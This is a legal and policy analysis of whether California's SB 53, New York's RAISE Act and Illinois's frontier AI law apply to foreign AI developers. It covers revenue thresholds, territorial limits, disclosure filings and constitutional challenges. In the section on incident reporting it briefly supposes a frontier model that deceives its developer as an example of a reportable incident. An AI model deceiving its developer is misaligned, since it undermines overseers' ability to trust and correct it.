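The Hangzhou company is a closer case. It could argue that it only uploaded files in China, did not target California, earned no money there, and that Californians chose to download the model themselves. However, SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available, including for copying or modification, and the company made its model available to everyone, including Californians. A popular open model would also remain on many computers in the state, whereas the flight attendants spent only a few hours there. The liberal construction clause probably resolves the case in favor of coverage.

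Whether free downloads count matters because several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, release their models' weights. If free downloads did not count, these developers could reach a large Californian audience without publishing a framework, while a competitor that charged for access would have to publish one.

For the Tokyo company, much depends on what its people and machines in California do. A research team in Palo Alto that designs the model's reinforcement learning is helping to develop the model, but a two-person office that recruits graduates is not.

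The facts of *Saberin* suggest how a court might treat the cases in between. Two executives decided to dismiss the worker while they were in Illinois, although one of them normally worked from home in California. A human resources employee in California gave some input and told the worker about the decision. Mayer Brown reports that the court found her involvement insufficient because the record did not show that she substantively took part in the decision or ratified it. Holland & Hart's *Good News for California Employers with Out of State Remote Workers* notes that the court's opinion is published, so it counts as precedent.

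By analogy with *Saberin*, a developer would have a weak connection to California if one engineer in San Diego sometimes commented on training plans from Tokyo, and a strong one if ten engineers there ran the safety tests. The analogy is limited because *Saberin* concerned two laws on arrest records, and Mayer Brown warns against treating it as a general rule.

The location of a company's servers may also connect it to California. If the Tokyo company deliberately keeps its weights in a Californian data centre, it is storing a frontier model in the state. If a cloud provider moves a backup there for a week without telling the company, a court would have good reason to ignore such a brief, accidental connection. A company that uses Californian servers to run its model for customers in Japan is arguably deploying the model from California. *Diamond Multimedia* suggests that it would owe a transparency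 report even though every customer is abroad.

The Riyadh company's standard contracts might specify California law, as technology contracts often do. That probably would not bring the company under SB 53. *Saberin* held that a clause choosing California law also adopts the state's presumption against extraterritoriality, unless the contract provides otherwise.

### The other duties

Kruger states that a link sufficient for one statute may not be sufficient for another. The same reasoning should apply to duties as different as publishing a framework and protecting an employee.

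| Duty | Literal wording | Likely reach if a court requires a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Any release to any outsider | Releases that reach people in California or that the developer makes from there |
| Incident reports | Any critical safety incident with any of the developer's frontier models | Incidents in California, and probably incidents elsewhere involving a model that Californians can use |
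| Summaries of risk from internal use | All internal use, wherever it happens | The same developers that owe a framework |
| No false or misleading statements | Any statement about the subjects the act covers | Statements made in California or directed at people there |
| Employee protections | Covered employees in any country | Employees who work in California, and perhaps others if managers there decide to punish them |

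The duty to report incidents should probably extend to incidents outside California. If a model deceives its developer in Seoul in a way that shows greatly increased risk, and hospitals in Los Angeles are using the same model, California has an obvious reason to know about it. The state has much less reason to ask about a model that nobody there can use.

The employee protections are likely to be the most geographically limited of these duties. A safety researcher who works in San Francisco for a Korean developer should have them, because California courts normally assume that the state's laws cover conduct within its borders. A colleague doing the same job in Seoul would struggle to claim them unless managers in California played a significant role in the retaliation.

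### Whether blocking Californian users ends the duty

Under the law's literal wording, a developer that blocks Californian users still has the framework duty, because it has trained a frontier model and its revenue from the rest of the world still counts. A company with $2 billion in worldwide sales, including $100 million from California, would have $1.9 billion left after withdrawing from the state completely. The developer would also still have to publish a transparency report for any new frontier model it released elsewhere.

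If a court required a connection to California, a genuine withdrawal would end the duty for a company with no other link to the state, but the company could still be penalized for earlier violations. Suppose the Seoul developer should have had a framework on 1 January, never published one, and left California on 1 June. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty for the five months it served Californians without one.

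The withdrawal would also have to be real. A notice in the terms of service barring Californians means little if the company still accepts payments from California. Checking users' internet addresses and billing details would be much better evidence. Some Californians would still use the product by disguising their location, but it would be harsh to treat a company as deploying its model to customers it had seriously tried to exclude.

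Resellers are a more common problem. If the Seoul developer licenses its model to a cloud company that offers it in California, the developer has made the model available to a third party that serves the state. To avoid this, the developer would need to restrict the licence as well as its own website.

An open-weight developer can't effectively withdraw a model it has released, because people who have the files can keep copying them, but it can exclude California from the licence for its next model. Tencent has similarly released some of its Hunyuan models under licences that exclude the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Such a licence would help the developer argue that it did not make the model available to Californians. The argument would be weaker if Californians could still easily download the weights, and weaker still if the developer knew that thousands of them were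 doing so.

### Whether one Californian product brings in every other model

Suppose the Seoul developer has three frontier models. It sells the first in California and the second only in Korea, and it uses the third only inside its own offices. Under SB 53's literal wording, its framework has to cover all three.

If a court required a connection to California, it could apply the whole framework duty to any developer with a sufficient link to the state. Or it could examine each model separately, in which case the framework would need to cover only models sold in California.

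SB 53's text supports applying the duty to the whole company. It refers to the developer's "frontier models" without distinguishing them by market, and it requires the framework to address internal use and unreleased weights. An American laboratory can't leave its most advanced model out of its framework just because customers don't have it yet, and it would be strange to let a foreign competitor in the same market leave out such a model.

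*Ward* offers a useful comparison because it shows how a strong enough connection to California can bring out-of-state activity into a required document. If California is a pilot's base of operations, the pay statement has to account for all the hours in the pay period, including those spent flying over other states. *Sullivan* is the better precedent for the developer, because the court separated work in California from work elsewhere. But overtime is easy to divide by day and place, while a laboratory's security practices and internal governance usually apply to all its models at once.

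The presumption would have more force against the duty to follow the framework than against the duty to publish it. Describing how it handles its Korea-only model is a small burden for the company, but exposing it to a California penalty because engineers in Seoul skipped a test on that model is a much greater intrusion. A court might hesitate to enforce the duty to follow the framework in that case, although the statute's text does not distinguish between the two duties.

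Unlike the framework, a transparency report is required for each release. If each release must have its own connection to California, the Seoul developer would owe a report for the model it sells in California but not for the one it sells only in Korea. It would still have to include the Korean model in its framework.

The analysis so far assumes that the product sold in California is a frontier model. Suppose instead that a developer sells Californians a small chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and keeps a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in Seoul. The law's literal wording still requires the developer to publish a framework, because the larger model makes it a frontier developer. Under the connection test, it probably would not have to publish one, because it does nothing with a frontier model in California.

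This leaves an obvious way around the act. The developer could use its large model to produce training data for the small one, then sell only the small one in California. It would earn money there from the large model's abilities without publishing anything about the large model's risks. The Attorney General could argue that the company is using the frontier model to serve Californians, but the company would have used it in Seoul, before any Californian opened the chatbot.

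## How does New York's matching revenue test treat foreign developers?

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same $500 million revenue test as California's SB 53, and the test very probably counts worldwide revenue. But the RAISE Act applies only to models with a link to New York, so a foreign company whose models have no such link has no duties under it, however much the company earns. In California, the same company would avoid SB 53's duties only if a court read a territorial limit into the law.

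The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also uses SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Probably no foreign developer has passed that threshold yet, so the act may affect few foreign companies at first.

### From a spending test to a revenue test

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The signed version applied only to "large developers". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), these were companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute to train one frontier model and more than $100 million on training compute in total.

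The signed version also defined frontier models differently. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A smaller model could qualify if its developer distilled it from a frontier model, giving it similar abilities, and spent more than $5 million on compute.

Lawmakers replaced these tests through a chapter amendment, New York's term for a bill that revises a law the governor has recently signed. They introduced the amendment, S8828, in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text is very close to SB 53's and has no spending test or distillation rule. Its definition of a large frontier developer is now the same as California's, which counts the revenue of affiliates.

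Hochul gave two reasons for wanting changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Government Technology reported that she also wanted "a unified benchmark" with California. Neither reason concerns foreign companies or explains why revenue is a better measure than spending. Matching California seems to have mattered more than the choice of measure.

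The two tests can give opposite results for foreign developers. Each imaginary company below offers its models to New Yorkers.

| Foreign developer | Original spending test | Amended revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Paris start-up: spent $300 million of investors' money on a model above 10^26 operations; has $40 million in revenue | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
| Osaka electronics group: spent $70 million on its only model above 10^26 operations; has $20 billion in revenue | Outside the act | Large frontier developer |
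| Shenzhen laboratory: spent $120 million distilling six small models from a frontier model, at $20 million each; has $900 million in revenue | Large developer | Outside the act |
| Bangalore software group: spent $400 million on a model above 10^26 operations; has $6 billion in revenue | Large developer | Large frontier developer |

A well-funded laboratory with few customers, like the Paris start-up, can build a dangerous model. The spending test that New York gave up covered such a laboratory directly. Under the revenue test, the laboratory must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it does not need a framework unless its affiliates earn enough.

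The Osaka group's low cost is plausible. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second needs about 28 million hours to reach the compute threshold. That costs about $111 million at an assumed $4 an hour, but only $69 million at $2.50. The original law would therefore have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

Dropping the distillation rule may matter more for foreign developers than switching to a revenue test. The rule could have covered models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, as the best-documented foreign models were. But it would have been hard to enforce, because the state would have had to show that a developer had used another model's output and that the two models had similar abilities.

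### Worldwide revenue, but only models linked to New York

The amended section 1425 in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state".

Lawmakers named New York in the scope clause but put no territorial limit on the revenue test in the definition of a large frontier developer. This is good evidence that they meant to count revenue earned elsewhere. The argument for counting worldwide revenue is therefore a little stronger than under SB 53, which has no territorial clause to compare with its revenue test.

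Suppose a developer in Seoul has $700 million in worldwide revenue, including $20 million from New Yorkers. Its worldwide revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and its sales in New York bring the model it sells there under New York's act. It would have the same duties if New Yorkers had paid it only $20,000.

New York's limit applies to each model separately. If the Seoul developer sells one frontier model in New York, sells a second only in Korea, and uses a third only inside its Korean offices, its New York framework has to cover only the first. The developer also doesn't have to give New York a summary of the risks from the third model, even if that model is its most capable. SB 53 probably requires a framework covering all three models once the developer has a sufficient link to California.

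A developer that trained a small chatbot in Seoul on a large model's output, and sold only the chatbot, would avoid both New York's act and SB 53. New York's original distillation rule might have covered the chatbot.

A group might avoid SB 53 by splitting a training run between subsidiaries. New York closes that gap by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so it can treat the subsidiaries as one developer.

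The act's definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that governments are not persons. A state-owned company is still a person, because the list includes corporations, but a research institute that is legally part of a foreign government could argue that the act doesn't cover it. The exemption for academic research applies only to accredited colleges and universities in New York, so a foreign university such as MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi couldn't use it.

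### The same four developers in New York

The next table uses the four hypothetical companies from the discussion of California's territorial reach. "The state" means New York or California, depending on the column.

| Developer | Does New York's act apply? | Does SB 53 apply, read literally? | Does SB 53 apply if a court requires a connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: sells access to its model in the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
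| Hangzhou: publishes its weights for anyone to download | Very probably | Yes | Probably |
| Tokyo: has staff or servers in the state but sells only in Japan | Yes, if the staff help develop the model or the servers run it | Yes | Yes, if it develops, stores, uses or deploys the model there |
| Riyadh: has no link to the state | No | Yes | No |

The Riyadh company can rely on section 1425 in New York, but in California it would need the presumption against extraterritoriality.

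The Tokyo company could have more duties under New York's act than under California's. If a team in Manhattan helps train its model, New York's act applies to that model, and the company must publish a transparency report when it releases the model in Japan. A California court that required a connection to the state would probably demand a report only if the release reached Californians or the company released the model from California.

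New York's clause sets no minimum for development "in part". Read literally, it covers a model if one engineer in Brooklyn wrote a few lines of its training code. A court might ignore such a trivial contribution, but the company would have to argue against the clause's wording.

New York's act is narrower on storage. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk mention the storage of a model, and a Californian court could treat storage in the state as a sufficient connection. New York's scope clause leaves storage out, so an unused copy of the Tokyo company's weights in a Buffalo data centre probably doesn't bring the model under the act.

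Some summaries describe New York's limit too narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the law applies to developers who "make their models available in New York", which would leave out the Tokyo company even if it had a large research team in New York. Eden (2026), in *New Yorks Raise Act A Critical Assessment*, reads the clause as broad enough to cover Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Baidu. Eden is right about territory, but each company would also need a model above the compute threshold.

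### What "operating" in New York means

The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it doesn't define "operating". The missing definition doesn't matter for most commercial products. If a New Yorker uses a chatbot that runs on servers in Singapore, the developer has still deployed the model in New York, because it made the model available to someone there.

Publishing weights that New Yorkers can download is also deployment. The meaning of "operating" matters more if the developer has tried to keep its model out of the state. Suppose the Hangzhou company's licence excludes New York, but a start-up in Queens downloads a copy from another website and runs it. The developer can argue that it hasn't deployed the model in New York, but the model is operating there, and section 1425 doesn't require the developer to run it.

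The company could reply that the act regulates developers, so a stranger's breach of its licence shouldn't create duties for it. The wording makes this argument difficult. Section 1428, which requires a filing with the state, applies when a large frontier developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in New York, but the drafters didn't word section 1425 that way. The literal reading of section 1425 makes sense for a popular model that thousands of New Yorkers run, but it would be harsh to apply it because of a single copy run in breach of the licence.

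Remote use within a company is harder to classify. Suppose a Tokyo employee visiting Manhattan uses an unreleased model that runs in Japan. The employee isn't a third party, so the company hasn't deployed the model. The model might count as operating only in Japan, where its computers are, or also in New York, where the employee gives it instructions and receives its answers.

The words "in part" favour the broader reading, and the act plainly addresses risks from internal use. But on that reading, an executive who used the model once while changing planes in New York could bring it under the act. A court would probably require more regular use.

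New York can settle such questions more easily than California can, because section 1429 lets the office that runs the programme adopt regulations to implement the act. The office could define "operating" and set a minimum for development in the state. SB 53 gives no agency a similar general power.

### A filing that SB 53 doesn't require

Large frontier developers have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the statement must include:

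- the developer's identity and every name it does business under;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its major owners; and
- three people whom officials can contact.

A foreign company with no New York office must still file a statement if it deploys a frontier model in the state. It must file before deploying the model, so the Seoul developer can't wait until it has found customers. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially.

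The ownership rules depend on whether the company is listed on a stock market. A listed developer, or one whose ultimate parent is listed, must name only owners of 50% or more. A private developer must name every beneficial owner of at least 5%, meaning the person who really holds the interest even if the register lists a partnership or nominee. It must also name anyone who held 5% at any time in the previous five years.

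If DeepSeek became a large frontier developer with a model in New York, it would have to name its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and any investor with a 5% stake. Alibaba, whose shares trade publicly, would disclose much less. These disclosures would only partly help officials work out whose revenue to add to a developer's own, because a company can control another by contract without owning any of it.

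Large frontier developers also pay for the programme in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't specify how to calculate them. If the programme cost $10 million and five developers paid equally, each would owe $2 million. If DFS instead split the cost in proportion to worldwide revenue, a group with large retail or telephone sales would pay far more than a specialist AI company.

After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, plus an amount equal to the assessments it owes. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

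New York's Attorney General can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. They cover false statements and failures to publish or transmit required documents, report incidents or follow the framework. The Attorney General could argue that a developer with a missing disclosure statement has also failed to transmit a required document. Section 1428 supports that argument because it allows the daily penalty in addition to others.

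A foreign developer would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident under New York's law, compared with 15 days under California's. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The incident can happen anywhere if the model has a link to New York. The Seoul developer would have to report a serious incident in Korea involving the model it sells to New Yorkers, but not one involving its Korea-only model.

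### Preparations by late 2026

In September 2026, the state appointed Marc Gilman as its deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. He was the first full-time hire of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which runs the programme within DFS. A registration portal opened on 10 November, according to the governor's release on SUNY's website, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026).

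A headquarters outside New York doesn't by itself exempt a company, according to The National Law Review's guide *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which advises developers to record their connections to the state in a coverage memo. The guide reports that DFS has told large frontier developers operating in New York to register by 1 January 2027. DFS's guidance also gives them 30 days after each calendar quarter to send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they agree another reasonable schedule with the office.

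As with SB 53's framework, a developer near the revenue threshold may have to register before its group has finished the year's accounts.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that must register. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can see whether a foreign company has registered. A company's absence from the list won't prove that it broke the law, because it may be below one of the thresholds or have no model linked to New York.

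### Illinois and its audits

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. New York and California both considered audits, but New York dropped them in its 2026 amendment and California did so in the September 2025 changes to SB 53.

An audit could be a much greater burden on a foreign developer than publishing a framework. An auditor would need evidence that the company follows its framework, such as test results and security records, and most of that evidence may be in Seoul or Hangzhou. The company's government might also object to sharing some of it with outsiders.

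A foreign developer therefore has more reason to contest its coverage in Illinois than in a state that requires only documents. Similar duties don't guarantee similar territorial reach. New York and California use the same compute and revenue tests, but their laws treat the Riyadh company differently because they are worded differently. The company would have to check Illinois's revenue definition and territorial wording before assuming that its position in either state applied there.

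### Whether New York's limit makes SB 53 broader

Cooley, like Morrison Foerster, contrast New York's express limit with California's silence, but Cooley also mention California's presumption against extraterritoriality.

California's Attorney General could argue that SB 53 must cover developers everywhere because it lacks New York's territorial clause. New York copied most of SB 53 almost word for word, and it would not have needed to add the clause if the copied words already applied only within the state.

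The dates undermine the argument. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 already covered only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and Newsom didn't sign SB 53 until September. New York's lawmakers therefore didn't write the limit in response to SB 53's lack of an express one. They kept it in 2026 when they replaced the rest of the act.

They may have had other reasons to keep it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the limit could help protect the act from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state burdens on trade with other states and countries. Legislatures also write down limits that courts would apply anyway, so that companies don't have to sue to find out whether a law covers them.

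The test in *North Alaska Salmon* concerns what California's Legislature intended. The New York Legislature's actions in 2026 are not part of SB 53's history, and New York's lawmakers had no authority to explain what California meant.

The Attorney General could make a better argument from the 2025 bill. California's lawmakers could have copied New York's territorial clause that summer and didn't. But this shows intent only if they knew about the clause and chose to omit it. Even then, it would add little to the comparison with California's own earlier AI laws, and more evidence of silence doesn't overcome the presumption.

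New York's law could be more useful to a court that has already decided to require some connection with California. The court would then have to choose which connections count, and it could draw on New York's list of developing, deploying or operating the model in the state. That wording has been enacted, but the rule is not yet tested. The list overlaps heavily with the development, storage, use and deployment listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. New York's legislature evidently thought such a limit compatible with nearly the same duties and the same revenue threshold.

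The two states' revenue tests have identical wording. If a New York court or DFS decided that "annual gross revenues" includes sales outside the United States, California's Attorney General could cite the decision to support the same reading of SB 53, though a California court wouldn't have to follow it.

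## Does the US Constitution or federal policy limit California's reach abroad?

The Constitution probably doesn't stop California from requiring a framework from a foreign developer that sells there, or from counting that developer's worldwide revenue. It would be a serious obstacle if the state tried to impose the same duty on a developer with no connection to California. Federal policy has changed little so far. By late November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53, and the Justice Department did not appear to have sued over it.

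A court would interpret the statute before turning to the Constitution. If it applied the presumption against extraterritoriality and required a connection with California, it would not have to decide the hardest constitutional question, which is whether the state can regulate developers that have no such connection. Courts also prefer readings that avoid serious constitutional doubts, so the doubts about a worldwide duty are another reason to require a connection.

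### What Healy and Ross decided

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations. The Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not burden this commerce in certain ways, even when Congress has passed no law. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly prohibits protectionism, which means favouring a state's own businesses over outsiders.

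SB 53 isn't protectionist, because it applies the same compute and revenue tests to a company in San Francisco as to one in Seoul, and many of the leading companies it burdens are Californian. A foreign developer would have to object instead that California is controlling conduct outside its borders.

That objection comes mainly from *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law on beer prices. Beer cost more in Connecticut than in neighbouring states, so people near the border drove across it to shop. Connecticut responded by requiring out-of-state brewers and importers to affirm each month that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island.

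The Court examined how the law affected prices in other states. Massachusetts required brewers to post their February prices on 1 January and keep them throughout February. On 6 February, the same brewers had to promise Connecticut that their March prices there would be no higher than their current Massachusetts prices. When brewers set a Massachusetts price, they therefore had to consider their Connecticut prices two months ahead.

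Justice Blackmun wrote that a state can't apply its law to "commerce that takes place wholly outside of the State's borders", even if that commerce has effects inside the state. He said courts should look at a law's practical effect, whatever the legislature intended, and ask what would happen if many states passed the same law. The Court also struck down the statute because it discriminated against brewers who sold in more than one state.

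A challenge to California's Proposition 12 later tested how broadly *Healy* applied. The law bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from those pigs' offspring. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on producers elsewhere. The two farm groups challenging the law estimated that compliance would raise farms' production costs by 9.2%. They conceded that the law did not favor Californian producers, but argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce outside the state.

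The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch read *Healy* as a case about protectionism and noted that virtually all state laws have effects outside the state. A company can no longer win just by showing that a California law changes what it does at home.

*Ross* left two arguments open. Six of the nine justices would still let courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The Court also did not decide whether a state can regulate transactions that have no connection to it, because Proposition 12 regulated pork sold in California. Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices had objected to an Illinois takeover law that could block share sales between people with no connection to Illinois. He noted that the Illinois law may have violated the territorial limits on state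 power rather than the Commerce Clause.

Lower courts have enforced such limits. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California reviewed a state law giving artists a 5% royalty when their work was resold. The court struck down the part that covered sales outside California by California residents and kept the rest. The decision is less secure after *Ross* because it relied on *Healy*, but in 2025 a different federal appeals court reached a similar result about Minnesota's limits on drug prices.

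### A disclosure duty on a seller and on an outsider

The Seoul developer that sells a frontier model to Californians would probably lose a Commerce Clause challenge. It chose to sell in California, and the starting point in *Ross* is the ordinary rule that companies selling in a state must follow its laws. Writing a framework is also a much smaller burden than rebuilding pig barns, as in *Ross*.

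SB 53 goes further than Proposition 12 in one respect, though. A farmer who sells pork in both California and Texas can still use small crates for pigs whose meat is sold only in Texas. But if the Seoul developer sells one frontier model in California and another only in Korea, its framework probably has to cover both.

Requiring the company to describe how it handles the Korean model is probably still constitutional. The same engineers and security staff may look after both models, so the information is useful to Californians. SB 53 also lets the developer choose its price and release date in Korea. In *Healy*, the Court objected to states making merchants seek approval before a transaction elsewhere, and SB 53 requires no approval.

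A penalty for skipping a promised test on the Korean model would be harder to defend, because no Californian could buy the model. If all fifty states had the same law, with the same $1 million maximum penalty, one skipped test could cost the developer $50 million. Under section 5(a) of the act, which AGORA reproduces, a court could block this application of the law and leave the rest in force.

The Riyadh developer, which has no link to California and sells only in the Gulf, has a much stronger case. *Ross* is little help to the state because there is no sale in California to regulate. The Attorney General would have to rely on the risk of the model causing a catastrophe in California, but Blackmun wrote that effects inside the state aren't enough. The state would probably lose, although a court might base its decision on due process or general limits on state power instead.

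### The argument that state AI laws regulate beyond their borders

The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for technology start-ups, makes the most developed published argument against state AI laws on these grounds in *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025). The paper relies on the Minnesota decision, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*. Minnesota had tried to control the prices at which drug manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside the state. The appeals court struck down the law without finding that it discriminated, and rejected the state's claim that *Ross* had overturned the older cases.

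The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, makes a related argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. It contends that recent state AI proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their benefits in the state. Both groups have a financial interest in weaker state regulation, but the objection has some basis. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule about training affects the product in every market.

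This argument works better against a law that dictates how to build a model than against SB 53, which lets developers choose their own safeguards. *Ellison* is also a narrow precedent, since it concerned prices in transactions wholly outside Minnesota. The network concedes that the law is less clear for statutes that fall between the extremes.

*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* gives the opposing view. It defends an earlier article's claim that a state can regulate online speech from elsewhere without necessarily violating the Commerce Clause, even if the regulation imposes significant costs in other states. Online companies can estimate each user's location and apply a state's rules only to users there. *Ross* supports the claim because it treats the cost of serving a regulated market as a normal result of choosing to serve it.

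The reply is persuasive for a developer that sells access to its model and can block Californians, but weaker for one whose open weights people have already downloaded. It also assumes that a company can avoid California's rules by not serving California, which isn't true if SB 53 is read literally. Anyone defending the act in court would therefore have a stronger case if they accepted that it applies only to developers with a connection to the state.

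A challenger might also quote Governor Newsom's signing statement, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, praised California's role in shaping AI policies "beyond our borders". But he was presenting the act as a blueprint for other states to copy, which is different from applying it to people in those states.

Critics of state regulation seem to doubt that courts will help them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) criticizes officials in New York, New Jersey and Maryland for celebrating their adoption of Californian standards. It describes *Ross* as part of "a significant retreat" by judges from policing state laws with out-of-state economic effects.

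### Foreign trade and California's worldwide tax formula

Courts review state burdens on foreign trade more strictly because the United States needs to deal with other countries as one nation. In the leading case, *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), local governments in California charged property tax on Japanese shipping companies' containers that passed briefly through the state's ports. Japan already taxed the same containers in full.

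The Supreme Court struck down the container tax because it created a substantial risk of multiple taxation by different countries and prevented the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade. The Court would not have considered either issue if the tax had involved only trade between states.

California did better with its tax on corporate income. The state started with a corporate group's worldwide income, then taxed a share of it based on how much of the group's payroll, property and sales was in California. If a group earned $1 billion worldwide and had 1% of its payroll, 2% of its property and 3% of its sales in the state, the average would be 2%, so California would tax $20 million of its income.

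In *Container Corporation v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983), the Court upheld this formula for an American packaging company with subsidiaries abroad. It left open whether California could also use the formula on a group with a foreign parent, then ruled that it could in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). Foreign governments had protested, and the British bank said that compiling worldwide accounts to Californian standards would be very expensive. Justice Ginsburg noted in her opinion that California accepted reasonable approximations and that Congress had considered prohibiting the method but never did.

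These cases give good support for counting global revenue under SB 53. If California can use a British bank's worldwide income to calculate a tax, it should also be able to use a Korean developer's worldwide revenue to decide whether the company is large. SB 53 also makes more limited use of foreign revenue than a tax does, since it only classifies companies by size and takes none of that revenue.

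However, *Barclays* supports only the way SB 53 measures revenue. Under the tax formula, a group with nothing in California has a Californian share of zero, so it owes no tax however much it earns elsewhere. SB 53's revenue test doesn't adjust for California's share. Read literally, it imposes the same framework duty whether Californians provide 60% of a developer's revenue, 2% or none. *Barclays* is therefore useful against the Seoul developer, which has Californian customers, but of little use against the Riyadh one.

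A safety duty also interferes with a company's operations abroad in a way that a tax doesn't. The tax formula took money from Barclays without regulating how its Nairobi branch lent, whereas a safety framework governs how engineers in Seoul test a model and who can access its weights. A company can pay tax to two countries on the same income, but it can't obey two safety laws that contradict each other.

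If China classified the security measures for a model's weights as a state secret, SB 53 would still require a Chinese developer selling in California to describe its security practices in its framework, but describing them too fully would be a crime in China. SB 53 makes no exception for foreign secrecy laws, so the developer would have to keep the description general or claim that the details are trade secrets. If neither worked, it would have the best foreign-commerce argument against the act, but only against the requirement to describe those security measures.

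### Could US–China talks displace the duty?

A state law can also be invalid if it conflicts with US foreign policy, under a doctrine called foreign-affairs preemption. The main modern case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), concerned a California law somewhat like SB 53. It required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs claim on unpaid policies.

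President Clinton had meanwhile reached an agreement with Germany to settle such claims through a German compensation fund. The insurers would disclose information voluntarily to an international commission, and the federal government promised to urge states to respect the arrangement. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that California's law requiring disclosure conflicted with this policy. Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the agreements didn't mention state disclosure laws.

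*Garamendi* shows that federal foreign policy can preempt a state law even if the law only requires disclosure and the companies it covers do business in California. But the Court relied on signed agreements and a consistent federal policy of encouraging voluntary disclosure. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it described these cases as involving a narrow presidential power to settle international claims.

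American and Chinese officials have discussed the risks of AI since at least May 2024, when they met in Geneva. Such talks wouldn't by themselves displace SB 53, because the two governments could exchange views about dangerous models while Alibaba, if it had a frontier model, published a framework under the act. An agreement between the governments to tell each other about accidents wouldn't conflict with the act either, since a company could also report them to California.

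The preemption analysis would change if the President signed an agreement about disclosure itself. If the United States and China agreed to exchange safety information about their laboratories only through government channels, and to protect each other's companies from separate demands, California's duty on a Chinese developer would look much like the insurance law preempted in *Garamendi*. The agreement would not help a Korean developer. Foreign-affairs preemption could therefore give companies from different countries different duties under the same statute, which the Commerce Clause would be unlikely to do.

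The federal appeals court covering California has gone further than *Garamendi*. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a state law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide because the law intruded on foreign policy, even though the court found no conflict with any particular agreement. SB 53 should survive this test because it names no country and takes no position on a foreign dispute. A California law aimed only at Chinese AI labs would be much more vulnerable.

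### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which opposes state AI laws, on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

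The order didn't repeal SB 53 or suspend any duty under it. EPIC, a privacy group, has argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. *Barclays* supports that view, because the Court refused to strike down California's tax method based on executive statements that lacked the force of law. A foreign developer would be unwise to ignore SB 53 because of the order.

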